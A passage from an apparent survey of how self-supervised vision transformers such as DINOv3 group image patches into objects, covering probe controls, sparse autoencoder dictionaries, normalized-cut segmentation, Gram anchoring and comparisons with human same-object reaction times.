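The concept should also have its boundary where people put it, including in disputed cases. Williams and colleagues' participants, for example, disagreed about the splash in the water. If a model matched people closely, its similarities for such cases would fall between those for pairs that clearly belong to the same object and those for pairs that clearly don't.

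A test also has to separate the concept from others that pick out nearly the same patches. Two identical mugs side by side distinguish "same object" from "same kind", and a white mug on a white plate distinguishes "same object" from "same texture". A napkin touching a mug's base is closer to the base than the mug's rim is, so a model that groups patches only by distance would group the base with the napkin before the rim. In most photographs, patches on one object tend to be close together and look alike, so a high average score on ordinary images does little to rule out these other concepts.

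Unusual images can help show which features a model uses to group things. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, give the example of a model that has to arrange frogs, cats, dogs and horses into a hierarchy. It might separate the frog because it is an amphibian, or because of the usual background in pictures of frogs. A picture of a frog on a sofa would help distinguish between these explanations. A similar test for objecthood might use a mug covered in fur, or a line drawing of a mug.

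Lastly, the model has to use the concept in its computation. If researchers remove only the information about which patches form the mug, the model's outputs about the mug should change.

A model may well pass some of these tests and fail others. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not have.

### Why a successful probe proves little

Probes are the most common way to test whether a concept can be read out of a model, but their results are easy to overrate. Suppose researchers train a probe on a million patches, each labelled with the object an annotator assigned it to. Training adjusts the probe until its outputs match the labels, regardless of how the probe produces the match. If the model has already grouped a mug's patches, the probe can use that grouping. If it has not, but the embeddings retain colours, edges and positions, the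 probe can learn to combine these into a grouping.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, in the extreme case where a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Raw pixels are such a representation. Engineers can train a network to turn pixels into object masks, but this doesn't show that the pixels were already divided into mugs and plates.

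Even a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, can build a concept that has no feature of its own in the model. For example, a model might have separate features for ceramic, upright surfaces and handles, but none for mugs. A weighted sum of the three would pick out most mug patches. The probe's success would show that the model's features can be combined to identify mugs, not that the model has a feature for mugs.

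### Weak probes and controls

One remedy is to keep the probe weak, so that it cannot compute much of the concept itself. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for their reporter, which is to penalise complexity. This should favour a direct translator, which only has to specify where each human concept lies in the AI's model, over a human simulator, which has to contain the whole human way of judging a scene. But the more detailed the AI's model is, the longer the translation becomes, and at some point it is simpler to imitate the human. A linear probe will also miss any grouping that the model stores in a form no weighted sum can recover.

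Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was a probe that used word embeddings from the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a set of 45 tags. They compared this with a control task in which each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags followed no pattern, the probe had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

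A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about the embeddings. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26).

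Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that can exploit position. Its probes used a language model's internal state at a given position in its reasoning to predict whether that state would help the model answer directly. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control. Object probes can also exploit position, because neighbouring patches usually share an object. A comparable control would shuffle the labels among pairs of patches that are equally far apart.

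Control tasks assume that embeddings cannot contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. The paper's own probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the high control score is that the random tags depend on the word's identity, which embeddings do contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the embeddings. This accounts for how hard the labels are to extract as well as how accurately the probe predicts them.

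Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does as well, the model's training contributed nothing to the result. If it does worse, training made the concept easier to read, but the probe may still be assembling the concept from parts.

Readouts without labels, such as affinity maps, don't learn from human outlines as a probe can. Human judgement can still affect the result, because researchers choose the layer, the similarity measure and the threshold, and may prefer settings that produce recognisable objects. A poor affinity map is also weak evidence that the model lacks a grouping. Cosine similarity compares whole embeddings, so information about colour, position and kind can hide a small component that marks which patches belong together.

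### Changing the model

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information a probe detects. The usual test is to delete the direction the probe found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the original embedding, the edited embedding is h − (h·w)w. A large drop in performance then counts as evidence that the model relied on the concept, and no drop as evidence that it did not.

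Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that neither conclusion follows. A new probe trained on the edited embeddings recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. To see how this can happen, suppose the model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. If the rest of the model reads the first number, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, performance stays the same even though the model depends on y.

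Jiang then used an existing method that deletes directions one after another until no linear probe beats chance, and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for the random deletions. These models processed sequences, on tasks such as tracking brackets, so the results are not evidence about vision models. But the same check would strengthen Li and colleagues' experiment, in which they shuffled the component that their object probe relied on. Training a new probe on the shuffled embeddings would show whether information about objects remained elsewhere in them.

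More ambitious interventions test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. Researchers take an internal value from a run on one input, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map that specifies which combination of numbers in the network encodes each variable in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment they obtained 100% agreement with an algorithm from language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A successful intervention can therefore result from the map's complexity rather than the network's own computation, just as a successful readout can result from the probe's.

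Linear maps prevent this, but using them means assuming that models store concepts linearly, and it is unclear how often they do. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists such cases in small networks, but reports no known case of a non-linear representation playing a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement. So a successful intervention is informative if the map is simple and the same map fails on an untrained network.

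### What dictionaries of DINOv2 contain

All of these methods start from a human concept and look for it in the model. Dictionary methods instead break the embeddings into recurring components, and people then work out what each component means. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each embedding as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with only a few nonzero weights z. Its training uses no labels, so it cannot learn a direction for mugs from annotators.

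Fel, Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 directions for a version of DINOv2 whose embeddings have 768 numbers (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2026). About eight directions per patch reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings. They then trained linear readouts for several tasks and calculated which directions the readouts depended on.

For segmentation on ADE20K, the 50 most important directions were all active along the borders of things, such as an animal's ears or the edge of a tower, so the readout's masks came mainly from borders rather than from units that covered whole objects. A border marks where an object ends, but not which other stretches of border belong to the same object.

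Classification of many categories relied on what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. Such a concept is active on the patches around an object but not on the object itself, and it disappears if the object is removed from the image. They interpret it as a kind of negation (the object is present, but not here), but allow that it might just be evidence about the object spread over its surroundings. Either way, searching only the patches the object covers would miss part of what the model represents about it. People can understand this concept once it is described, but they would not name it when asked what is in the picture.

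These results describe what the trained readouts used, and DINOv2's own computation may use something else. The dictionary's units may also differ from the model's own. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched units from dictionaries of DINOv2 and CLIP to concepts that people had annotated. A dictionary can split one concept over several units, such as a bird's striped belly into one unit for stripes and one for bellies, so they allowed groups of units to count as a match. They also built pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, to test whether the matching units switched on or off with it. Of the measures they tested, only these two reliably distinguished trained dictionaries from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the changed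 images, perhaps because having more units creates more chances of a coincidental match.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a similarly cautious conclusion after studying dictionaries for DINOv2 and two other vision models. They had a language model describe what a unit responded to, then use that description to predict how active the unit would be on new patches. The predictions' accuracy did not correlate with the standard quality measures for dictionaries, and those measures did not correlate with each other.

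### One concept, one direction?

Most dictionary methods and linear probes assume some form of the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model stores each concept as a direction, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can meet the geometric conditions even if none of its directions matches a human concept.

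DINOv2 meets those conditions only in part. Fel and colleagues found that its directions overlapped more than those in a random dictionary. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and marked two ends of a single property. A few directions were active almost everywhere and encoded position. Within one image, the patches formed smooth gradations that followed the shapes of objects, even after the researchers removed position information.

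The proposed alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, is that a patch embedding is a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few landmarks. A patch on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animal landmarks, in which "rabbit" dominates, with a mixture for its place in the image and another for its depth. The idea comes partly from how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of values, so its output always lies within the shape that those values span, and the layer then adds up the outputs of its heads. The set of all points you can get by adding one point from each of several shapes is called their Minkowski sum.

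Suppose one attention head can output any point on the line from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and another any point on the line from (0, 0) to (0, 2). Their sums fill a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high. But two heads that each fill a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high would produce the same set of sums, so someone who saw only the sums could not tell which pair of heads had made them. Fel and colleagues show that this ambiguity is general, and infer that researchers will need the attention weights and the separate outputs of the heads to recover a model's concepts.

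If they are right, a concept is a region near a landmark, and a probe should measure how close an embedding is to that landmark. Moving an embedding far enough along a "rabbit" direction would take it past the landmark, to where no real embedding lies. In support, they report that about ten landmarks per image reconstruct the embeddings at least as well as a sparse autoencoder does, but they still call the proposal a working hypothesis. The mathematical argument covers only what attention adds to an embedding, and its landmarks come from the patches of a single image, so it does not establish that different images share them. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) also searches for directions, but in a different quantity, which summarises how the network behaves around a given input. In tests on DINOv2 and DINOv3, dictionaries built from this quantity generalised better than dictionaries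 built from the embeddings.

None of these proposals removes a difficulty with objecthood, which is that "on the same object" is a relation between two patches. A model can have a direction or a region for "mug" because each patch either lies on a mug or does not. But in a photograph of two identical mugs, the model might give the patches on one mug one tag and the patches on the other mug a second tag, then use different tags in the next photograph. A dictionary built from many images could easily miss these tags because none would have a constant meaning. To find such a grouping, researchers have to compare the embeddings of patches within one image, as Li and colleagues' probe does with pairs of patches.

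## How object outlines appear in models trained without labels

Researchers first noticed these groupings in 2021, in the attention of DINO, a self-distillation model from Facebook's research lab. In the last layer, each attention head gives the class token a set of weights over the image patches. Caron and colleagues plotted these weights as images and found that they often followed the outline of the main object. The weights from some heads outlined smaller or partly hidden things, such as a flag or some bushes.

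"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" compared masks made from DINO's attention with outlines that people had drawn in PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs. Each mask consisted of the patches that together received 60% of the attention. The average overlap (intersection over union) was 45.9% for a small DINO model, 27.3% for a supervised model of the same design, and 22.0% for a network with random weights. Supervised training had therefore improved the overlap only slightly. DINO's masks were rough, but it had not been trained to produce masks.

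Attention maps are imperfect evidence of grouping. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) reports that DINO's maps tend to highlight the foreground even when the query comes from a background patch. If a patch of grass attends to a dog, it takes in information from the dog, but the model doesn't necessarily group the two together.

### Affinity maps and the Gram matrix

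Much later work therefore compares the patches with each other, using the Gram matrix. Each of its rows is the affinity map of one patch. Suppose an image has only four patches, with A and B on a dog and C and D on grass:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The affinity map for A is bright over the dog and dark over the grass. Researchers can build the table from the patches' keys, queries or values instead of their embeddings.

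Turning an affinity map into a segment requires a threshold. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) lowered the threshold step by step rather than relying on a single value. At each step they measured how much of the object and how much of the rest of the image the segment covered. In one good case, the segment covered more than 96% of the object before spreading beyond it, but in another it spread early. Over 1,020 trials, DINOv2 did best, and MAE beat the original DINO. Convolutional networks, an older design that processes images with small local filters, did poorly even when trained with DINO's method.

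### Cutting out an object

That test starts from a point that researchers have placed on a known object. In unsupervised object discovery, the program has to find the object from the image alone. Two well-known methods, LOST and TokenCut, treat the patches as nodes in a graph and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. TokenCut then divides the graph with a normalised cut, the same principle used by the Normalized Cuts algorithm that Martin and colleagues compared with people, but its similarities come from learned embeddings instead of contour and texture.

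A good division should cut weak links and leave strong ones intact. For two groups S and T, cut(S, T) is the sum of all similarities between them, and assoc(S) is the sum of all similarities between patches in S and patches anywhere in the image, including S itself. The cost of the division is

cut(S, T) / assoc(S) + cut(S, T) / assoc(T).

Separating the dog from the grass cuts four links of 0.2, or 0.8 in total. Rows A and B of the table each sum to 2.3, so assoc is 4.6 for the dog. Rows C and D each sum to 2.2, so assoc is 4.4 for the grass. The normalized cut is 0.8/4.6 + 0.8/4.4, or about 0.36. Separating only A cuts links of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, or 1.3 in total, and gives a normalized cut of 1.3/2.3 + 1.3/6.7, or about 0.76. The program chooses the split with the lower value, so it separates the whole dog from the grass.

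Dividing by assoc matters more in larger images. With 50 dog patches, 146 grass patches and the same similarities, separating the dog from the grass would cut links with a total similarity of 1,460, while splitting off one dog patch would cut only 73.3. A program that only minimised the cut would therefore split off a single patch. After dividing by assoc, the values are about 0.47 for the whole dog and 0.99 for the single patch, so separating the whole dog becomes the better choice.

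There are about 5 × 10⁵⁸ ways to divide 196 patches into two groups. That is too many to try, so the algorithm solves the easier problem of assigning each patch a number instead of a group. These numbers form an eigenvector of a matrix built from the similarities. In the four-patch example, both dog patches get 1 and both grass patches get about −1.05. Dividing the patches at the average of these numbers separates the dog from the grass.

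The program still has to determine which side is the object. *Reference-based Category Discovery* (2026) describes the rules in MaskCut, an extension of TokenCut to several objects. The foreground must contain the patch with the largest number, ignoring the sign, and fewer than two of the image's four corners. Otherwise the program swaps the two sides. The largest-number rule tends to favour the smaller region. In the image with 50 dog patches, the dog's numbers would be about five times as large as the grass's, so the dog would be the foreground under this rule. In the four-patch example, the rule would narrowly favour the grass.

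MaskCut then excludes the patches it has already assigned and cuts again to find the next object. CutLER trains an object detector on the resulting masks instead of human-drawn ones.

### Scores on real photographs

The usual score for object discovery, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlaps the box of any annotated object by more than half. A method can reach 100% by finding one object per image, even if it misses the others.

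Siméoni and colleagues ran TokenCut on the output embeddings of many models and searched for the best similarity threshold for each model. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026), Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues first used standard TokenCut, which takes the keys of the last layer, then a version that selected attention heads from all layers.

| Model and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
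|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, outputs (Siméoni and colleagues) | 66.1 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| DINO (ViT-Base), outputs | 60.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2, outputs | 55.6 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text, outputs | 20.5 | 24.7 | 18.6 |
| DINOv3, last-layer keys (Rawlekar and colleagues) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected heads | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

DINOv3 scored highest of the models that Siméoni and colleagues tested, but it beat the original DINO, from 2021, by only about five or six points. With last-layer keys, DINOv3 scored less than half as high. Part of that gap may reflect model size, since Siméoni and colleagues tested the largest DINOv3. But they also point out that keys worked best for the original DINO and are not reliably the best choice for other models.

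Videos with several objects are harder. According to *VVitCutLER* (2026), CutLER's masks reached an average precision of about 29 out of 100 on YouTube-VIS, a video dataset, even when an overlap of one half counted as a match. The paper's method scored higher, but could still merge objects that were very close together or looked alike.

### Why long training blurred the maps

DINOv3's segmentation accuracy peaked after about 200,000 training steps and later fell below its early level. By 600,000 steps, the model's affinity maps were clearly noisy.

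Siméoni and colleagues found that patch embeddings were becoming more like the class token, which summarises the whole image. They think this happens because the training target for whole images gradually comes to dominate the one for patches. A map could blur as patches come to share information about the whole image. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If both patches also store the same whole-image information as a third number, they become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their similarity rises to 4/5.

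Gram anchoring counteracts this by penalising changes in the similarities between patches relative to an earlier version of the model. If the similarity between dog patch A and grass patch C was 0.2 in the earlier version and is now 0.6, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 for the entry AC and the same for CA, or 0.32 in total.

Siméoni and colleagues introduced the penalty only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On the scene dataset ADE20K, the overlap between predicted and annotated regions rose from 50.3% to 53.6%, and to 55.7% when the earlier version used as an anchor processed the images at twice the resolution. Classification accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (88.2% before, 88.0% after). Versions from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked equally well as anchors, but a version from a million steps made the results worse. *HERO* (2026), which describes a model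 for tissue images in cancer research, applied the same remedy, using a version saved before the model's patch embeddings began to decay.

ADE20K's segmentation test scores categories, though, so two neighbouring dogs count as one region. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DINO models of four sizes with and without the extra target for hidden patches that DINOv2 and DINOv3 use. The extra target improved segmentation at every size, but it made ViT-Base worse at keeping objects separate. The affinity map of a window spread across the whole building, and the model was more likely to swap the masks of two similar dogs when they overlapped in a video. Both problems were milder in a larger model. Gram anchoring, with an anchor trained without the extra target, made ViT-Base much better at matching patches between a crop and the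 full image, but did not consistently improve the larger ViT-Large.

A separate fault of vision transformers is that a few patches get abnormally large embeddings, which show up as specks in the maps. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) credits Darcet and colleagues with finding these artefacts in supervised and self-supervised models. The usual explanation is that the network stores information about the whole image in patches with little content, such as empty sky. The remedy is to add registers, extra embeddings that belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store this information. DINOv3 has four registers, and the lengths of its patch embeddings stayed stable throughout training. Its maps still decayed, so registers do not prevent the blurring that Gram anchoring repairs.

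### Why matching views might group patches

DINO's training target applies to the class token, so it is not obvious why patches on the same object should become similar. Matching small crops of an image to large ones, which Caron and colleagues emphasise, rewards the network for connecting parts with wholes, but the small crops are not essential to the outlines. Training without them only reduced the overlap with human outlines from 45.9% to 45.1%. Three other methods that match views of an image, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, scored between 46.3% and 47.8%. Matching two different large crops might still be essential.

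Rawlekar and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention. The class token has to summarise the image from its patches, and they argue that a rich summary requires matching patches with a similar appearance and context. Patches on the same object would then learn to attend to each other. If so, the grouping should appear in the patches' own queries, keys and values, and before the last layer. They found it in all three, and in heads from layers 8 to 10 as well as the last layer. In the last layer, 4 of the 12 heads did not contribute to it consistently. But supervised models also build a summary from patches, so this account does not explain their much worse last-layer maps.

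The choice of training photographs may matter too. If a picture shows one dog, most large crops will include it, and a model can match them efficiently by representing "dog". Its representations of patches on the dog would then be similar because they all carry information about dogs. If so, two dogs would merge, and training on less carefully selected pictures would produce worse outlines. Web-DINO, a model with 7 billion weights trained on uncurated web images, has a CorLoc of only 26.1 on VOC 2007, which is consistent with the second prediction. However, it is about eighty times the size of the DINO model that scored 60.1, and the loss of detail in long training mainly affects large models, so its low score could be due to either the pictures or this loss of detail.

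Other kinds of training can also produce outlines. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that attention maps from MAE and BEiT, which are trained to fill in hidden patches, could match objects about as well as DINO's. Maps from supervised models and CLIP were much worse in late layers, but the gap was smaller in early and middle layers. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) obtained outlines from ordinary supervised training by redesigning the transformer. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes could tell figure from ground in all 25 pretrained models tested, which covered several kinds of training, but did much worse on networks with random weights. Training therefore seems to be necessary, but it doesn't have to involve matching views. Matching views may instead help keep the grouping visible in the last layer.

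### From clusters to objects

Finding that a model's patches cluster along outlines doesn't by itself show that the model represents the scene as objects, because a normalised cut always returns two groups, even for a photograph of an empty lawn. Repeating the cut returns more groups, and a person has to decide when to stop. The groups also depend on the threshold for keeping links between patches. If the program kept only links above 0.5 in the four-patch example, it would separate the dog from the grass. At 0.85 it would also split the grass in two, and at 0.1 it would leave everything connected.

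The worked example would be the same if A and B lay on two similar dogs. The program would cut out both dogs together, and the value it minimizes would not reveal the mistake. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method only separates foreground from background and cannot divide the foreground into an unknown number of individual objects.

Methods of this type work best when one object stands out. *ProGuT* (2026), a paper on segmenting forests, argues that MaskCut and CutLER fail in forests because the most prominent division is between the canopy and the ground. They return large blobs instead of the individual trees a forester would need to count, and training a detector on the blobs cannot correct this.

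These choices don't fully explain the differences between models, however. Siméoni and colleagues used the same procedure for every model and searched for each model's best threshold, but scores on VOC 2007 still ranged from 14.2 to 66.1. Some embeddings therefore make it much easier to separate a main object from its surroundings. This is evidence that object structure can be read from the embeddings, but not that the model uses objects as units. Tests on chosen pairs of points depend less on the clustering procedure. They include Li and colleagues' probe for whether two patches belong to the same object, and Adeli and colleagues' comparison with people's reaction times.

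### Building in a place for each object

Slot-based object-centric learning gives the network separate places to put objects, so researchers don't have to search for them afterwards. In Slot Attention, the best-known method, a small set of embeddings called slots compete for parts of the image over several rounds. The network then usually reconstructs the image from the slots and produces a mask for each one, as *Slot State Space Models* (2024) describes. Because the network is trained to reconstruct the image, it needs no human outlines. Dinosaur, a later method, reconstructs DINO embeddings instead of pixels.

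If this works, the mug has its own slot, and researchers know where to look for it. But the designer usually fixes the number of slots in advance, which raises the same problem as choosing the number of clusters. If there are too many slots, the mug may be split between two. Research on this continues, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) is about merging slots.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that slots are no longer needed for separating objects. They compared slot methods with general segmentation models on computer-generated scenes of 11 to 23 objects. For each true object, they took the predicted mask that overlapped it most, then averaged these overlaps. The best slot method scored 29.9%, compared with 63.8% for a segmentation model called HQES and 69.7% for Segment Anything. Neither segmentation model was trained on these scenes.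 Once a program has the masks, it can cut out each object and encode it separately, with no fixed limit on the number of objects.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to classify photographs with misleading backgrounds. On one test, CLIP was right 91.9% of the time without masks. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when the researchers chose the mask that gave the correct label the highest probability, which requires already knowing the label. When the program chose a mask without the label, accuracy fell to 88.6%. The researchers conclude that separating objects is largely solved, but selecting the relevant one is not.

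This argument is strong for engineers who need object masks, but it does not settle whether objects can emerge without labels, because HQES and Segment Anything were trained on masks that showed them what to outline. Rubinstein and colleagues question whether the field should insist on unsupervised learning, and note that infants can learn from motion and depth as well as still images. But infants are not given outlines, so a model trained on masks for 11 million pictures is a poor guide to what they could learn from those cues.

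## Whether model grouping predicts human same-object judgements

Researchers can avoid the choices that clustering requires by asking only whether two points in a picture are on the same object, and they can ask people the same question. In the two-dot task, a person looks steadily at one dot while a second appears some distance away. A picture then appears behind the dots, and the person presses one of two buttons to say whether both dots are on the same object.

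People usually judge correctly whether two dots are on the same object, so we can learn little from their answers about which pairs are hard. Their reaction times vary much more. A reaction time covers everything from seeing the picture to pressing the button, so its absolute length is hard to interpret. But if people take 60 milliseconds longer over one pair of dots than over another in the same picture, they probably spent the extra time working out whether the dots were on the same object.

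Korjoukov, Jeurissen and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Course of Perceptual Grouping in Natural Scenes*, gave this task to 20 people, using 24 photographs that each showed two animals or two vehicles. In a picture of two tigers, one dot stayed on a tiger's body, while the second could be nearby on the body, twice as far away on the body, or at that same larger distance but on the head. People took 590 ms on average when the second dot was nearby, 29 ms longer when it was farther away on the same part, and 66 ms longer when it was farther away on a different part. The delays also appeared when people had to keep their eyes on one dot, so eye movements did not explain them.

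A second experiment used the same photographs, some of them upside down. One group said whether each picture showed animals or vehicles, which took about 490 ms either way up. A second group did the two-dot task and needed 656 ms even for the easiest pairs. Inverting the picture slowed this group by 83 ms when the dots were on different parts of an object, but by only 24 to 36 ms when they were on the same part. Korjoukov and colleagues concluded that people first recognise what kind of object they are seeing and then use that knowledge to group its parts. The two-dot task asks a more complicated question, which may explain some of the gap between the groups, but it can't explain why inversion slowed only one of them.

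### Grouping that spreads

One explanation for these delays is that attention starts at the first dot and spreads through the object until it reaches the second. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, 2016) turns this idea into a model that predicts the delays. At every point inside a shape, the model finds the largest circle that fits within the outline, and attention spreads at a speed proportional to that circle's diameter. Each circle's width counts as one step, or "growth cone". Attention therefore crosses 4 cm of a mug's body in one step where the circles are 4 cm wide, but takes four steps to travel 4 cm along a handle that is 1 cm wide.

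For simple wedge shapes, the growth-cone model accounted for 72% of the variation in reaction times, compared with 49% for the distance between the dots. Each step in the model added about 22 ms to the reaction time. The model also outperformed the alternatives on outline drawings of the animals and vehicles, including scrambled ones that were hard to recognise. On the colour photographs it was no better than the alternatives. Jeurissen and colleagues had given it only the outlines, so it had no information about a tiger's stripes or what people know about tigers.

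The same idea could explain why people respond faster to a second point if it lies on the object they are already attending to, an effect called the same-object advantage. In the classic 1994 demonstration, Egly, Driver and Rafal showed people two parallel bars and briefly marked one end of one bar. People then noticed a target faster at the other end of that bar than at an equally distant place on the other bar. *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?* points out that this difference was only 13 ms, compared with 40 ms for marking the target's own location. Several similar studies found no significant advantage. Jeurissen and colleagues varied the width of the bars and found that the advantage peaked 119 ms later for narrow bars than for broad ones, as expected if attention moves more slowly through narrow regions.

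Spreading attention may not fully explain reaction times. Biswas and colleagues had people divide photographs into segments of their own, and found that reaction time rose with distance for dots in the same segment (average correlation 0.23) but fell with distance for dots in different segments (−0.09). Over all trials, the two trends nearly cancelled out. A model in which attention has to travel from one dot to the other does not explain why people would respond faster to more distant pairs.

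### Seventy-two people and nine models

The earlier photographic experiments used few pictures, and nobody had used them to compare a wide range of vision models. In 2026, Adeli and colleagues published a much larger version, with 72 students and photographs from COCO. They chose images in which one annotated object covered the centre and a second object overlapped it. The first dot was always at the centre. The second was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, on the same object or a different one, so each image had four versions. After excluding unsuitable pictures, they had 255 images and 1,020 trials. Each student saw only one version of an image, so the average time for each trial came from about 18 people.

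The students were right 90% of the time, and none scored below 78%. They were faster when both dots lay on one object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. When the dots lay on different objects, distance made little difference. The students also slowed down when the dots fell on parts with different textures, when an edge inside the object came between them, when a dot was on a narrow part or near the outline, and when the picture contained several things of the same kind.

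To test a model, the researchers joined the last-layer embeddings of the two patches under the dots into one list. A small neural network, the readout, then classified each pair as "same" or "different". They trained it on about 30,000 other pairs of dots, placed on COCO's training images by the same procedure, and tested it on the 1,020 trials. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A second readout of the same design predicted reaction times. It learned from 90% of the trials and predicted the other 10%, with a different 10% held out each time. The score was the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual reaction times, which measures how well the readout ranked the trials from fast to slow. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

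| Model | Training | Grouping accuracy | Correlation with human times | Share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (ViT) | Self-distillation | 91.9% | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 (ViT) | Self-distillation | 89.0% | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | Copies a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE (ViT) | Masked image modelling | 80.7% | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO (ViT) | Self-distillation | 76.5% | 0.298 | 0.71 |
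| ViT | Supervised, larger ImageNet | 72.2% | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| ViT | Supervised, ImageNet | 70.6% | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised, larger ImageNet | 67.4% | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised, ImageNet | 60.0% | 0.197 | 0.47 |

After learning from a DINOv3 transformer, the convolutional network ConvNeXt grouped patches far better than either supervised transformer, so good grouping doesn't require self-attention.

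DINOv3's accuracy, measured as agreement with COCO's annotations, is slightly higher than the students'. This doesn't mean it is better at seeing objects, because the readout was trained on 30,000 examples of those annotations, while the students had 32 practice trials, had to answer quickly and could look directly at only one dot.

### How much of the ceiling is left

Adeli and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling by splitting the students into two random halves, averaging the reaction times in each half, and correlating the averages. The mean correlation over 20 splits was 0.42. They scored each model against the same halves and divided the result by 0.42, which gave DINOv3 a score of 0.83, and they acknowledge that a gap remains.

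That figure probably understates the gap. A score of 1 would mean that a model predicts one half of the students as well as the other half does, but each half has only about nine people per trial, so its averages are noisy. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a model that predicted the true average time for every trial would correlate with each half at about √0.42, or 0.65. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.) On a scale where that model scores 1, DINOv3 scores 0.348/0.65, or about 0.54, and the supervised transformers score about 0.38. The ranking of the models doesn't change.

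The weakest ConvNeXt in the table could barely tell same from different, at 60%, yet its correlation with human response times was more than half as large as DINOv3's. Embeddings with little usable information about which patches belong together can therefore predict much of what makes a trial slow or fast. They may still encode, for example, that a dot lies on a striped surface or a thin leg. The evidence about objects thus comes mainly from the difference between the models, rather than from DINOv3's score alone.

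### Prediction without fitting

An earlier model from the same group, published by Adeli and colleagues in 2023, predicted reaction times without being fitted to human times. In the model, attention starts at the patch under the central dot and spreads step by step to patches with similar embeddings. The number of steps needed to reach the second dot is the predicted reaction time. The model predicted people's times better than models built on convolutional networks did. However, when the dots were on different objects, it predicted longer times for dots that were farther apart, while distance had almost no effect on the students' times.

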